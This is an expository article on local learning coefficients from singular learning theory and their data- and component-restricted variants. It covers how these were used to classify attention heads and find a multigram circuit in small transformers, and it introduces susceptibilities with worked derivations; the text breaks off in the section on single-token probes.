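# Data-restricted learning coefficients and susceptibilities: linking the complexity of neural networks to their behaviors

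## How a learning coefficient measures the complexity of a trained network

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the complexity of a trained neural network. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, and expresses how precisely the network's weights must be set to keep its predictions as good as they are. The more the weights can change without making the predictions worse, the lower the coefficient and the simpler the network. Since 2024, researchers have also computed the coefficient on chosen kinds of data and introduced a companion quantity, the susceptibility, which measures how an average over nearby weight settings would change if the training data shifted slightly. They use both for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network and how that produces its behavior.

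### Loss and redundant weights

A language model has millions or billions of weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The model takes a stretch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Its loss at one position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6 nats. The empirical loss is the average over the positions in a finite sample of text, and the population loss is the average over the whole distribution the text comes from. The theory is about the shape of the population loss, but nobody can compute that loss exactly for real text, so in practice researchers use the empirical loss in its place.

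Many different weight settings compute the same function, or almost the same one. For example, a ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron, outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. Doubling the weights leading into such a neuron and halving the weights leading out therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, told Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that this kind of symmetry is rather boring, since it follows from the choice of neuron. He is more interested in redundancy that varies from one solution to another. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values, so a solution with many such neurons has far more weights that are free to vary than one that uses every neuron.

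This is why the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. Engineers can often delete many of a trained network's weights, or train a much smaller network to imitate it, with little loss in performance. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) take these results as a sign that the amount of information in a trained network depends only partly on its size. They propose measuring complexity by how much the weights can change without raising the loss much.

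### Volume scaling

Take a network with trained weights w₀, and suppose that no nearby setting has a lower population loss. Fix a small ball around w₀ and a tolerance ε. Some of the settings in the ball have a loss that exceeds the loss at w₀ by less than ε; call the volume they fill V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, so does this volume, and for very small ε it follows a power law:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

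The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. (In some cases a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side, but this doesn't change λ.) A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so plenty of good settings remain even when the tolerance is strict.

The exponent λ can also be interpreted as a number of bits. The smaller the low-loss region, the more bits it takes to specify it within the ball. Halving an already small error tolerance divides the region's volume by 2^λ, so specifying it takes λ more bits. For a network with an LLC of 40, each halving of the error tolerance requires 40 more bits of precision in total across its weights.

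In the textbook case, the loss rises quadratically in every direction, as it does at the bottom of a bowl. With d weights, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, and each weight contributes one half. A model has this value when the data fully determine its weights.

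Directions in which the loss rises more slowly contribute less. If the loss rises as the fourth power of a weight's displacement, the permitted width is proportional to ε^(1/4), which is much larger than √ε when ε is small, and the direction adds 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss can vary over its full range however small the tolerance is, so it adds 0.

Two weights can also share a single constraint. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example K(u, v) = (u + v)², where K is the excess loss. K depends only on the sum of the weights, so raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. The weights with K below ε form a diagonal strip where u + v lies between −√ε and √ε. Inside a fixed neighborhood, the strip keeps its length as ε shrinks, while its width falls in proportion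 to √ε. Its area is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 even though there are two weights. If K were u² + v² instead, the low-loss region would be a disc of area πε, and λ would be 1. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10.

Changing coordinates to s = u + v and t = u − v turns the strip into an ordinary case of an unused direction, because the loss becomes s², which does not depend on t. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates never alters the LLC. The table adds cases from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

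| Excess loss near the minimum | Number of weights | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| a·w₁² + b·w₂² + c·w₃², with a, b, c positive | 3 | 3/2 |
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ unused | 3 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 3 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 1/2 |
| w₁² · w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/4 |

In the first row, the LLC is 3/2 whatever the values of a, b and c. Making the bowl steeper changes the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent, so the LLC does not measure curvature. Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing it as the breadth of a basin. In the last row, the LLC is 1/4. Adding one half for the square and one quarter for the fourth power would give 3/4, but contributions add only when the loss is a sum of separate terms. In a product, each weight affects the loss only while the other is away from zero. The low-loss settings therefore form a cross along the two axes, which has much more area than a small blob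 at the center would. A deep network's loss has many such interactions, because the effect of a weight in one layer depends on weights in the next, so nobody can find its LLC by inspecting the formula.

### From Watanabe's theory to an estimate

Sumio Watanabe defined the learning coefficient in 2001 and built singular learning theory around it. A model is singular when different weights can give the same predictions, which breaks an assumption behind much of classical statistics. Watanabe's coefficient describes the entire space of weights. According to the theory, Bayesian learning favors solutions with lower coefficients when accuracy is equal. The coefficient is very hard to derive for most models. Lau and colleagues defined a local version, restricted to the neighborhood of one trained setting of the weights, and introduced a way to estimate it for networks of realistic size.

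Measuring a volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions is hopeless. The estimator works instead with a probability distribution over weight settings, the local posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² )

Here Lₙ is the empirical loss on n examples. The first term in the exponent makes settings with low loss more probable, and the second makes settings far from w₀ improbable, with γ controlling the strength of this effect. β is called the inverse temperature, a name that comes from physics. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains that a physical system at a given temperature occupies its possible states with probabilities of the same exponential form, with energy in place of loss. The distribution concentrates on the settings of lowest loss when β is high and spreads out when β is low. Ji and colleagues compare sampling from this distribution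 to dropping marbles near the bottom of a valley and recording how high each one comes to rest.

The estimate of the LLC is the average height of the marbles, suitably scaled:

estimated λ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) under the local posterior − Lₙ(w₀))

The exponent λ can be recovered from an average loss if we ignore the pull toward w₀ and the difference between empirical and population loss. If the volume with excess loss below ε is c·ε^λ, then the volume with excess loss very near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the posterior weights each of those settings in proportion to exp(−nβε). Averaging ε under the product of these two factors gives exactly λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For the loss (u + v)², the posterior makes u + v Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value.

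Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following a result of Watanabe's, and sample from the local posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD starts at w₀ and takes many small steps, each combining a move toward lower loss on a random batch of data, a pull back toward w₀, and random noise. Later users have chosen other temperatures. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to about 22 for their language models, so an average rise in loss of one nat would give an estimate of about 22.

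Theorists have derived the exact coefficients for one family of networks of useful size, deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with those values and found close agreement in networks of up to 100 million weights. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the exact values are unknown for the networks people care about, and sampling introduces errors. For those networks, Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons in which only one thing varies. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different training settings. Most runs ended with a training loss of practically zero, so the loss did not distinguish them, but the LLC estimates did. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum went with lower estimates and with better accuracy on new images.

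### The parts and behaviors of a language model

Most of the research on language models concerns transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token in the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads do much of this updating. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The head computes these attention weights anew for each text, using trained weights that stay the same. Each layer contains several heads that run in parallel. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that heads and other components all add their outputs to the same running total, which lets researchers break the computation into separate contributions.

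It also lets a researcher remove one contribution. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a head's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks how the predictions change. If the loss on some kind of text rises sharply, the head was helping to predict that text. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used ablation to find out what each head in a small transformer does. For each head, they searched 100,000 text samples for the thousand tokens whose loss rose most when the head was ablated, then checked what those tokens had in common. Ablation can miss a role that several heads share, because the others may compensate when one is gone. It also differs from the LLC, which depends on small changes to the weights rather than on removing a component.

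The behavior researchers have studied most closely in this way is completing induction patterns. In the sequence A B C A B, a good guess for the next token is C, because C followed B last time. This guess requires no knowledge of what the tokens mean. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) identifies the attention heads responsible by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. Two heads in different layers produce the guess together. The earlier one, a previous-token head, adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of C is marked as preceded by B. The later one, the induction head, attends from the second B to the marked position and raises the probability of C.

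Induction heads appear rather abruptly during training, and the change shows up in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of a two-layer transformer with about three million weights at many points in training, then divided training into five stages at the points where the LLC curve levels off. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, and then common sequences of a few tokens. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The first four stages appeared again in each of five training runs from different starting points. Most of the boundaries between stages are hard to see in the loss curve alone.

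But the LLC curve only showed that something had changed. To learn what, Hoogland and colleagues had to measure the model's predictions and the behavior of its heads separately. An LLC for the whole model combines everything its weights have to get right, from grammar and closing brackets to copying repeated names. The definition also allows one to compute the loss on a selected part of the data, or to let only some of the weights vary, and Wang and colleagues did both. The question is whether the resulting number can be tied to one behavior, such as completing induction patterns.

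## Learning coefficients for one kind of data or one part of the network

Wang and colleagues defined two restricted versions of the LLC. Their data-restricted LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, in place of the loss on the whole training distribution. Their component-restricted LLC holds most of the network fixed and lets only one component vary, usually an attention head. Researchers can also combine the two, for example to get the coefficient of a single head on code. (The paper itself uses the names "data-refined" and "weight-refined".)

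### Definitions and a toy case

Let v be the weights of the component and u all the other weights, with trained values v₀ and u₀, and let L_q be the average loss on data from a distribution q. With u fixed at u₀, the settings of v near v₀ for which L_q(u₀, v) exceeds L_q(u₀, v₀) by less than ε fill a volume that is again roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. The exponent λ is the LLC of the component v on the data q. It is the component-restricted LLC if q is the training distribution, the data-restricted LLC if v contains every weight in the network, and the ordinary LLC if both are true.

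To estimate the restricted coefficient, SGLD updates only the weights in v and draws its batches of text from q. The final average of the loss also uses text from q. The local posterior depends on both v and q, so each combination of component and data needs its own sampling run.

Suppose a toy network has two weights, a and b, both zero after training. The excess loss is a² on data of kind A and b⁴ on data of kind B. If the training data are half A and half B, the excess loss on all data is a²/2 + b⁴/2. The factors of one half don't affect the exponent.

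| Data | Weights that vary | Excess loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | a and b | a²/2 + b⁴/2 | 3/4 |
| A | a and b | a² | 1/2 |
| B | a and b | b⁴ | 1/4 |
| All | b | b⁴/2 | 1/4 |
| A | b | 0 | 0 |

On data of kind A, the weight b has no effect, so it adds nothing to the coefficient. The same is true of a on data of kind B. The last row combines the restrictions, and its coefficient is 0 because b can take any value without changing the loss on A. Likewise, a head in a real network with a coefficient near zero on some kind of text would hardly matter for predicting that text.

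The coefficients in the toy case add up because each weight affects the loss on only one kind of data, but coefficients don't add in general. In the earlier example (u + v)², each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 when it varies alone, because the other weight can't compensate for the change. The two weights still have a joint coefficient of only 1/2 when they vary together. Ji and colleagues measured a smaller discrepancy in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Their joint estimate for the eight heads of the first layer was 5.8% lower than the sum of the eight separate estimates. Coefficients for different kinds of data can also fail to add. If the loss is a² on both A and B, each has a coefficient of 1/2, and so does the mixture.

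The definition requires that no nearby setting of v has a lower loss on the chosen data. The toy case meets this requirement, but a trained network may not, because training at best finds a minimum for the mixture of all the data. Suppose the loss is (a − 1)² on A and (a + 1)² on B. The combined loss is lowest at a = 0, but the loss on A alone falls as a moves toward 1. SGLD then drifts toward the lower loss, and the estimate can be negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to check that the trained weights are at a minimum even for the full training distribution, and that the weights probably aren't at one in the middle of training. Ji and colleagues get around this by measuring how far the altered model's predictions are from those of the trained model, instead of how well they match the actual text. That distance is zero at the trained weights and can't be negative,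 but it penalizes any change in the predictions, including one that improves them.

### Sorting attention heads by their curves

Wang and colleagues tried the restricted coefficients on a small transformer whose training Hoogland and colleagues had already divided into five stages. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, no other kind of layer, and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. It was convenient to study because it is small enough for researchers to examine every head. Training ran for about 50,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, books and source code. The paper names each head by its layer and position, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

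To judge whether the coefficients distinguish heads that do different things, Wang and colleagues classified the heads by where they attend and by the results of their ablation search. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, and 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. Head 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token. The paper calls the remaining eleven multigram heads because they mainly help to predict multigrams, which are common sequences of a few tokens. The tokens of a multigram need not be adjacent, as in "prevent … from" or an opening bracket followed some words later by a closing one. Some multigram heads are quite specialized. For example, closing brackets, quotation marks and similar symbols make up 98% of the thousand tokens whose predictions worsen most when head 1:5 is ablated.

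Wang and colleagues then estimated the component-restricted LLC of every head at many points in training, which gives one curve per head. The curves start out similar and gradually separate, and heads of the same type tend to have curves of similar height and shape, with peaks at similar times. To check this, they used clustering algorithms to sort the curves into a chosen number of groups without any information about what the heads do.

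In layer 1, the groups matched the functional types well. When set to find two groups, the algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. A random split into two and six would do this one time in 28. When set to find four groups, the algorithms divided the multigram heads into three pairs. One pair was 1:5, the bracket head, and 1:3, which completes constructions such as "neither … nor". Both heads match an opening with a closing. The heads in each of the other two pairs had no obvious function in common.

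The groups were less tidy in layer 0. With two groups, the multigram head 0:0 ended up with the previous-token and current-token heads. With three groups, either 0:0 or 0:5 split off, depending on the algorithm. At step 8,500, head 0:0 spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and it only later became an ordinary multigram head. The curves may therefore reflect a real difference in how it developed, even though it ended up the same type as its neighbors.

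Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the curves, since the standard measures of cluster quality gave no useful guidance with only eight curves per layer. The algorithms received each head's curve on code as well as its curve on the Pile, so the groups reflect both. Wang and colleagues report that they could not have clustered the heads with confidence from the values at the end of training alone, so the analysis needs the whole curves.

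Wang and colleagues counted the distinct multigrams among the thousand tokens most affected by ablating each multigram head. Heads with higher final coefficients tended to have more distinct multigrams. In layer 1, the heads with low coefficients were the induction heads and the bracket-matching heads, whose behavior one can describe with a short rule.

This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a number of bits. A rule such as "repeat what followed this token last time" is the same whatever the tokens are, while each memorized phrase adds to what the weights have to encode. But the comparison within layer 1 involves only six multigram heads, and the count measures the variety among a head's thousand most affected tokens, not everything the head has memorized. There is some support from other settings. Jesse Hoogland, one of the paper's authors, told Filan in the AI safety research podcast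 episode *38.2* that Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had found a very clean correlation between the learning coefficient and the size of the task a small network had to memorize.

### Code and the two induction heads

Wang and colleagues also computed data-restricted LLCs for the whole network on many kinds of text, including simple stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and several human languages. The resulting curves looked much like the original curve shifted up or down, except the one for code, which had a different shape. Among the abstracts, mathematics had the highest LLC, followed by computer science, physics and economics. They found this order unsurprising but offer no independent measure to compare it with.

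Wang and colleagues combined the two restrictions to study code more closely. Code contains many induction patterns, because programs repeat variable names and bits of syntax, but many of the phrases that multigram heads have memorized are rare in it. They therefore predicted that switching from the Pile to code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, would lower the coefficients of the multigram heads and raise those of the induction heads, which is what they found.

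Switching from the Pile to code also separated the two induction heads. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 had nearly identical coefficients on the Pile at the end of training, but the coefficient of 1:6 was clearly higher on code. This suggested that 1:6 had specialized in the kinds of repetition common in code. Wang and colleagues checked this by ablating each head and reading the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For 1:6, these passages more often involved punctuation, special characters and other structural elements. The check is informative because ablation doesn't use the coefficient, but it relies on reading examples, and the paper doesn't report how often each kind of repetition appeared.

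On code, the coefficient of head 1:7 peaked several thousand training steps before that of 1:6, which suggested that 1:7 had formed first. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a score for in-context learning, the degree to which a model predicts better when it has more text to go on. The score is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th, so it falls as the model gets better at using the earlier text. They ablated one of the two induction heads at a time, so that the score depended mostly on the other, and tracked the score over training. Whichever head they ablated, the score fell at about the time the other head's coefficient peaked, so the coefficients had correctly indicated the order in which the heads formed.

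The rise on code is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues interpret a head's coefficient on the Pile as the information it holds about all the patterns there, and its coefficient on a subset as the information it holds about the patterns in that subset. On this interpretation, a subset should never have a higher coefficient than the whole. This is true of the exact LLC, provided the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss for each part of the data. If code makes up a fraction p of the training text, the excess loss on all the text is at least p times the excess loss on code. Any setting of the weights with excess loss below ε on all the text therefore has excess loss below ε/p on code. The low-loss region for all the text thus fits inside the low-loss region for code, and dividing ε by p changes only the constant in the power law, so the coefficient on code can't be larger than the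 coefficient on all the text.

The estimates can nevertheless rise, because they also depend on how steeply the loss increases. Wang and colleagues set the inverse temperature so that nβ = 30 and the strength of the pull toward the trained weights to γ = 200. Suppose that a weight a affects only the predictions on code, that its excess loss there is 100a², and that code is a tenth of the text. The excess loss on all the text is then 10a². The exact LLC is 1/2 in both cases. But the pull toward the trained weights adds another 100a² to the exponent of the local posterior, and the estimates come to

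- on all text: 30 × 10 / (2 × (300 + 100)) = 0.375
- on code: 30 × 100 / (2 × (3,000 + 100)) ≈ 0.484

The estimate is higher on code because code depends on this weight more heavily than the average text does. The induction heads may have higher estimates on code because the GitHub sample contains patterns that are missing from the training text, or because the weights are not at a minimum for code, but a similar effect could also explain it. If so, the experiment shows that code is more sensitive than ordinary text to changes in the induction heads. That is enough to support the claim that head 1:6 is specialized, but it is weaker evidence about how much information the head holds. Determining whether a subset's coefficient measures the complexity of a behavior needs other kinds of evidence.

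### How a one-layer model led to the multigram circuit

The paper's most original result came from an unusual choice of data. For part of its training, a two-layer transformer behaves much like a one-layer transformer. It can predict simple multigrams but can't yet complete induction patterns. The two models begin to diverge around the third of the five stages. Wang and colleagues suspected that heads in different layers might then start to work together on more complicated multigrams, and that this might push out some of the simple ones they had learned.

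To track what each head had learned about simple multigrams, they trained a separate one-layer transformer. They still computed the loss on ordinary text, but it now measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from the one-layer model's, instead of how well they matched the actual next token. A one-layer model can predict simple multigrams but little beyond them, so a head's coefficient under this loss should reflect its part in predicting simple multigrams and not in anything more advanced.

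Early in training, these coefficients were close to those for the Pile. Around the third stage, they began to fall relative to the Pile coefficients. Some of the largest relative drops were easy to explain, because the previous-token, current-token and induction heads had all helped predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 but had other functions by the end of training. The multigram heads in layer 0 also showed a large drop, while the coefficients in layer 1 kept rising for a time. This was surprising, because ablation indicated that the layer 0 heads mainly helped predict multigrams throughout training.

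Wang and colleagues proposed that the layer 0 heads were ceasing to predict some simple multigrams and had begun passing information to the multigram heads in layer 1, which used it to predict more complicated ones. They then looked for evidence of this with other methods.

Ablation at different points in training showed that some multigrams had moved between heads. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, and 0:0 helped with "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago". Head 0:7 changed even more. Early on, it helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end, none of these were among the tokens most affected by its ablation. Ablating it then mostly hurt the prediction of closing brackets and quotation marks, much as ablating 1:5 did.

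To test whether 1:5 depended on the layer 0 multigram heads, Wang and colleagues used a more selective kind of ablation called path patching. They replaced the outputs of those heads with average values, but only in the input to 1:5, so the rest of the network still received the normal outputs. They ran the test on artificial sentences containing parentheses. With nested parentheses, the loss rose at the point in training where they had expected the heads to change roles. With unnested parentheses, the ablation hurt performance somewhat during the fourth stage but had little effect by the end of training. So 1:5 can close a simple pair of parentheses largely without the layer 0 heads, but it depends on them when the parentheses are nested.

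Further evidence came from composition scores, which are computed from the weights and measure how strongly a later head, in choosing where to attend, draws on the directions in which an earlier head writes its output. During the fourth stage, the scores between the layer 0 and layer 1 multigram heads rose together, while those between the layer 0 multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall. Wang and colleagues call this cooperation the multigram circuit. The intervention on head 1:5 is good evidence for the part of the circuit that handles nested brackets. The evidence that the other layer 1 heads rely on layer 0 in a similar way is weaker, because it comes mostly from composition scores, which show that two heads can communicate but not what the model uses the connection for.

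The coefficients contributed to this discovery only by singling out a group of heads whose behavior didn't fit the obvious explanation. Other methods established what those heads were doing. Hoogland similarly told Filan that the sign of information moving between layers "can set you off", but that ablations were still needed to verify the coordination. He added that he and his colleagues did not yet fully understand the model.

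### Other training runs and simpler measures

The results so far come from one model, but Wang and colleagues trained three more that differed only in their random starting points. Each developed previous-token, current-token, induction and multigram heads, and the curves looked broadly the same. Clusters fitted to the first model also sorted most of the heads in the new models correctly, with a few mistakes in layer 0. In one model, for example, the clustering failed to separate the current-token head from the others.

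The runs also differed. Two of the four models had two induction heads, and the other two had only one. A model with a single induction head can't use one for code and another for other text, so training doesn't always produce the contrast between 1:6 and 1:7. In some runs, the LLC of the whole network never declined as it did in the third stage of the first model, but the coefficients of the multigram heads began to fall after the second stage in every run.

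Wang and colleagues also asked whether simpler measures would have given the same results. Some of these come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the trained weights. Its trace adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. The trace for the whole network showed some of the boundaries between stages but missed the one between the second and third. The trace for single heads distinguished some of the types, but the curve of induction head 1:6 looked much like those of the multigram heads. On code, the trace was too noisy to interpret.

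The details of this comparison are more mixed than the paper's summary, which says that the LLC consistently outperforms the alternatives. Wang and colleagues consider their results for the Hessian trace on code inconclusive, because the noise might come from the way they measured it. They also consider their results for the rank of the Hessian, the number of directions in which the loss has any curvature, inconclusive. Half the rank is in principle a lower bound on the LLC, but the results depended heavily on the threshold below which they counted a curvature as zero. The Hessian trace also has a practical advantage, because its results changed little with the settings of the estimator, while the LLC needed careful tuning.

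Ablation was a stronger alternative to the LLC. Wang and colleagues ablated each head throughout training in three ways: they set its output to zero, replaced it with its average, or replaced it with its output on another text. All three distinguished several types of heads and took less computation than the LLC. The LLC curves made it easier to recognize heads 1:6 and 0:5 as distinct, while the ablation scores made it easier to see that head 0:0 was unusual for much of training. At the end of training, the third kind of ablation ranked the heads in almost the same order as the LLC, so it would have been enough for someone who only wanted to rank the heads of a finished model. The coefficients were more useful when Wang and colleagues used whole curves or changed the data.

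Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the values of their estimates are accurate, but they expect a head with a higher estimate to have a higher true coefficient. This is a reasonable working assumption, and the clustering and ablation results suggest that the order carries real information about the heads, but it doesn't follow from the theory. With the settings they used, a component with one weight and an excess loss of 100a² has an estimate of about 0.48, while a component with two weights and an excess loss of c² + d² has an estimate of about 0.23. The true coefficients are 1/2 and 1, so the estimates put the two components in the wrong order. This happens because steep directions count almost fully toward the estimate, while shallow ones count for little. It may also partly explain why the final LLC estimates ranked the heads in much the same order as the Hessian trace,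 which depends entirely on steepness.

### Later uses of data restriction

Later researchers have applied data restriction to questions that the 2024 experiments did not address, such as whether a change in the data affects two algorithms differently when both fit the training data perfectly. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied small transformers trained to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested. A model could therefore reach perfect accuracy on the training data either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. One can tell which rule a model has learned only by testing it on the missing strings.

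Wang and Murfet estimated the whole-network LLC of 15 of these models on the original data and on two altered versions. One version had extra strings that were correctly nested except for two surplus closing parentheses at the end. On these data the coefficient rose substantially for models that check the nesting and hardly changed for models that count, as Wang and Murfet had predicted. The other version had extra strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Wang and Murfet chose these to raise the coefficient of the counting models, but it fell for all the models, most of all for those that check the nesting. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for their prediction method, which assumes very small changes. The experiment shows that changing the data can affect the coefficients of two algorithms differently even when both have perfect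 accuracy on the training data.

Ji and colleagues combined both restrictions in a much larger model. They measured the learning coefficient of each of Pythia-1B's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers, the other main type) on generated strings of nested brackets. Because the data came from one task with a known solution, they could compare each component's coefficient with its role in a circuit they had identified by other means.

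Timaeus, the research organization where four of the 2024 paper's five authors worked, describes the restricted coefficients as a step from the LLC of a whole model toward the finer resolution of susceptibilities. A data-restricted LLC replaces the training distribution with another one, while a susceptibility measures how an observable responds to a very small shift in that distribution. According to *Structural Inference* (2025), for a suitable observable, a component's susceptibility is approximately proportional to the rate at which its restricted LLC changes as the data shift.

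Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, also evaluate a model away from its training distribution, but to measure susceptibilities, and they cite the data-restricted LLC as a precedent. They trained a transformer on grids of occupied and empty cells, each with a connected path of occupied cells from bottom to top. The training data mixed grids of many densities, and they measured the model's susceptibility at one density at a time.

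## Susceptibilities: how the posterior responds when the data shift

A susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of an observable changes as the share of some other data in the training mixture grows from zero. An observable can be any function of the weights, such as the loss on a set of test questions.

Let q be the training distribution and let q′, the probe distribution, be some other source of text, such as computer code. The mixture

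q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′

takes a share h of its text from q′ and the rest from q. The loss is an average over the text, so the loss on the mixture is L(w) + h·ΔL(w), where L is the loss on q and ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. The local posterior becomes

p_h(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·[L(w) + h·ΔL(w)] − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² )

If ⟨φ⟩_h stands for the average of an observable φ under this distribution, the susceptibility of φ is

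χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0

A positive χ means that the average of φ rises as the data shift toward q′. The factor 1/nβ is included only to keep later formulas short. The definition also works without a mixture. Hitchcock and colleagues apply it to any data distribution that depends smoothly on a parameter, such as the density of occupied cells in their grids.

### The covariance formula

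Estimating the derivative directly would take one sampling run at h = 0 and another at a small h, and sampling noise could easily exceed the difference between the two averages. A standard argument from statistical physics makes the second run unnecessary.

Let g(w) be the exponential above at h = 0. Then ⟨φ⟩_h = N(h)/Z(h), where

- N(h) = ∫ φ(w)·exp(−nβh·ΔL(w))·g(w) dw
- Z(h) = ∫ exp(−nβh·ΔL(w))·g(w) dw

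Differentiating with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβ·ΔL(w) inside each integral. At h = 0 the remaining exponential equals 1, which gives

- (dN/dh)/Z = −nβ·⟨φ·ΔL⟩
- (dZ/dh)/Z = −nβ·⟨ΔL⟩

Brackets without a subscript are averages at h = 0. By the quotient rule,

d⟨φ⟩_h/dh = (dN/dh)/Z − (N/Z)·(dZ/dh)/Z = −nβ·( ⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩·⟨ΔL⟩ )

The expression in parentheses is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing by nβ leaves

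χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL]

Estimating the susceptibility therefore only requires sampling weights from the posterior for the original data, recording φ and ΔL at each sample, and computing their covariance.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, explain the formula by picturing the samples as a cloud of points. Adding a little of the probe data multiplies the weight of each point by exp(−nβh·ΔL(w)), so points with an above-average ΔL count for less and the others count for more. The average of φ falls if φ tends to be high at the points that lose weight, and stays the same if φ is unrelated to ΔL. They apply the same formula to a nine-billion-weight model that scores answers to prompts, using its losses on benchmark questions as the observables.

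A susceptibility can be computed without retraining the network, but it is a prediction about the local posterior. A network retrained from scratch on the shifted data could end up in a different region of weight space, which the formula does not cover.

The name comes from magnetism, where susceptibility is the rate at which a material's magnetization changes when a weak external field is switched on. Physicists can compute it from the fluctuations of the magnetization when there is no field. Here the shift in the data corresponds to the field, and the observable corresponds to the magnetization. Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to show how covariances reveal hidden structure. They divided a 20 × 20 grid of interacting spins with a wall that had a single gap, then measured how one spin on the left covaried with the total magnetization of each half. At intermediate temperatures,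 the covariance with the left half reached at least 25 times the covariance with the right half, revealing the wall. Near the temperature at which the whole grid becomes ordered, the ratio fell toward 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both zero after training, and the training data are half kind A and half kind B. The excess losses are

- on A: ½(3a² + b²)
- on B: ½(a² + b²)
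- on all the data: L = ½(2a² + b²)

Let the probe distribution be A, so that ΔL = ½a². We set nβ = 10, omit the pull toward the trained weights, and use L itself as the observable.

The local posterior is proportional to exp(−10a² − 5b²). This makes a and b independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances 1/20 and 1/10. Since b is independent of ΔL, only the a² in L contributes to the covariance:

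Cov[L, ΔL] = Cov[a², ½a²] = ½·Var(a²)

For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v, the variance of its square is 2v². Here that is 2/400, so the covariance is 1/400 and χ = −1/400.

Differentiating directly gives the same answer. The loss on the mixture is (1 + h/2)·a² + b²/2, so the variance of a becomes 1/(20 + 10h) while the variance of b stays at 1/10. The average of the original loss L is then

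⟨L⟩_h = 1/(20 + 10h) + 1/20

Its derivative at h = 0 is −10/400, or −1/40, and dividing by nβ = 10 gives −1/400. The result is negative because predictions on A depend more heavily on a, so having more of A in the data keeps a closer to its trained value and lowers the average loss on the original data.

Now suppose another probe distribution favors a slightly different value of a, so that ΔL = c·a for a constant c. The covariance of a² with a is the average of a³, which is zero because the posterior is symmetric. The susceptibility of L is therefore zero however large c is. A direct calculation again confirms this. The minimum of the new loss moves to a = −hc/2, but the spread around it does not change. The average of L rises by h²c²/4, which has zero derivative at h = 0 even though the minimum moves in proportion to h.

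### Single tokens as probes

The probe distribution can be as narrow as one token y after one context x. If ℓ(x,y) is the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

χ(x,y) = −Cov[φ, ℓ(x,y) − L]

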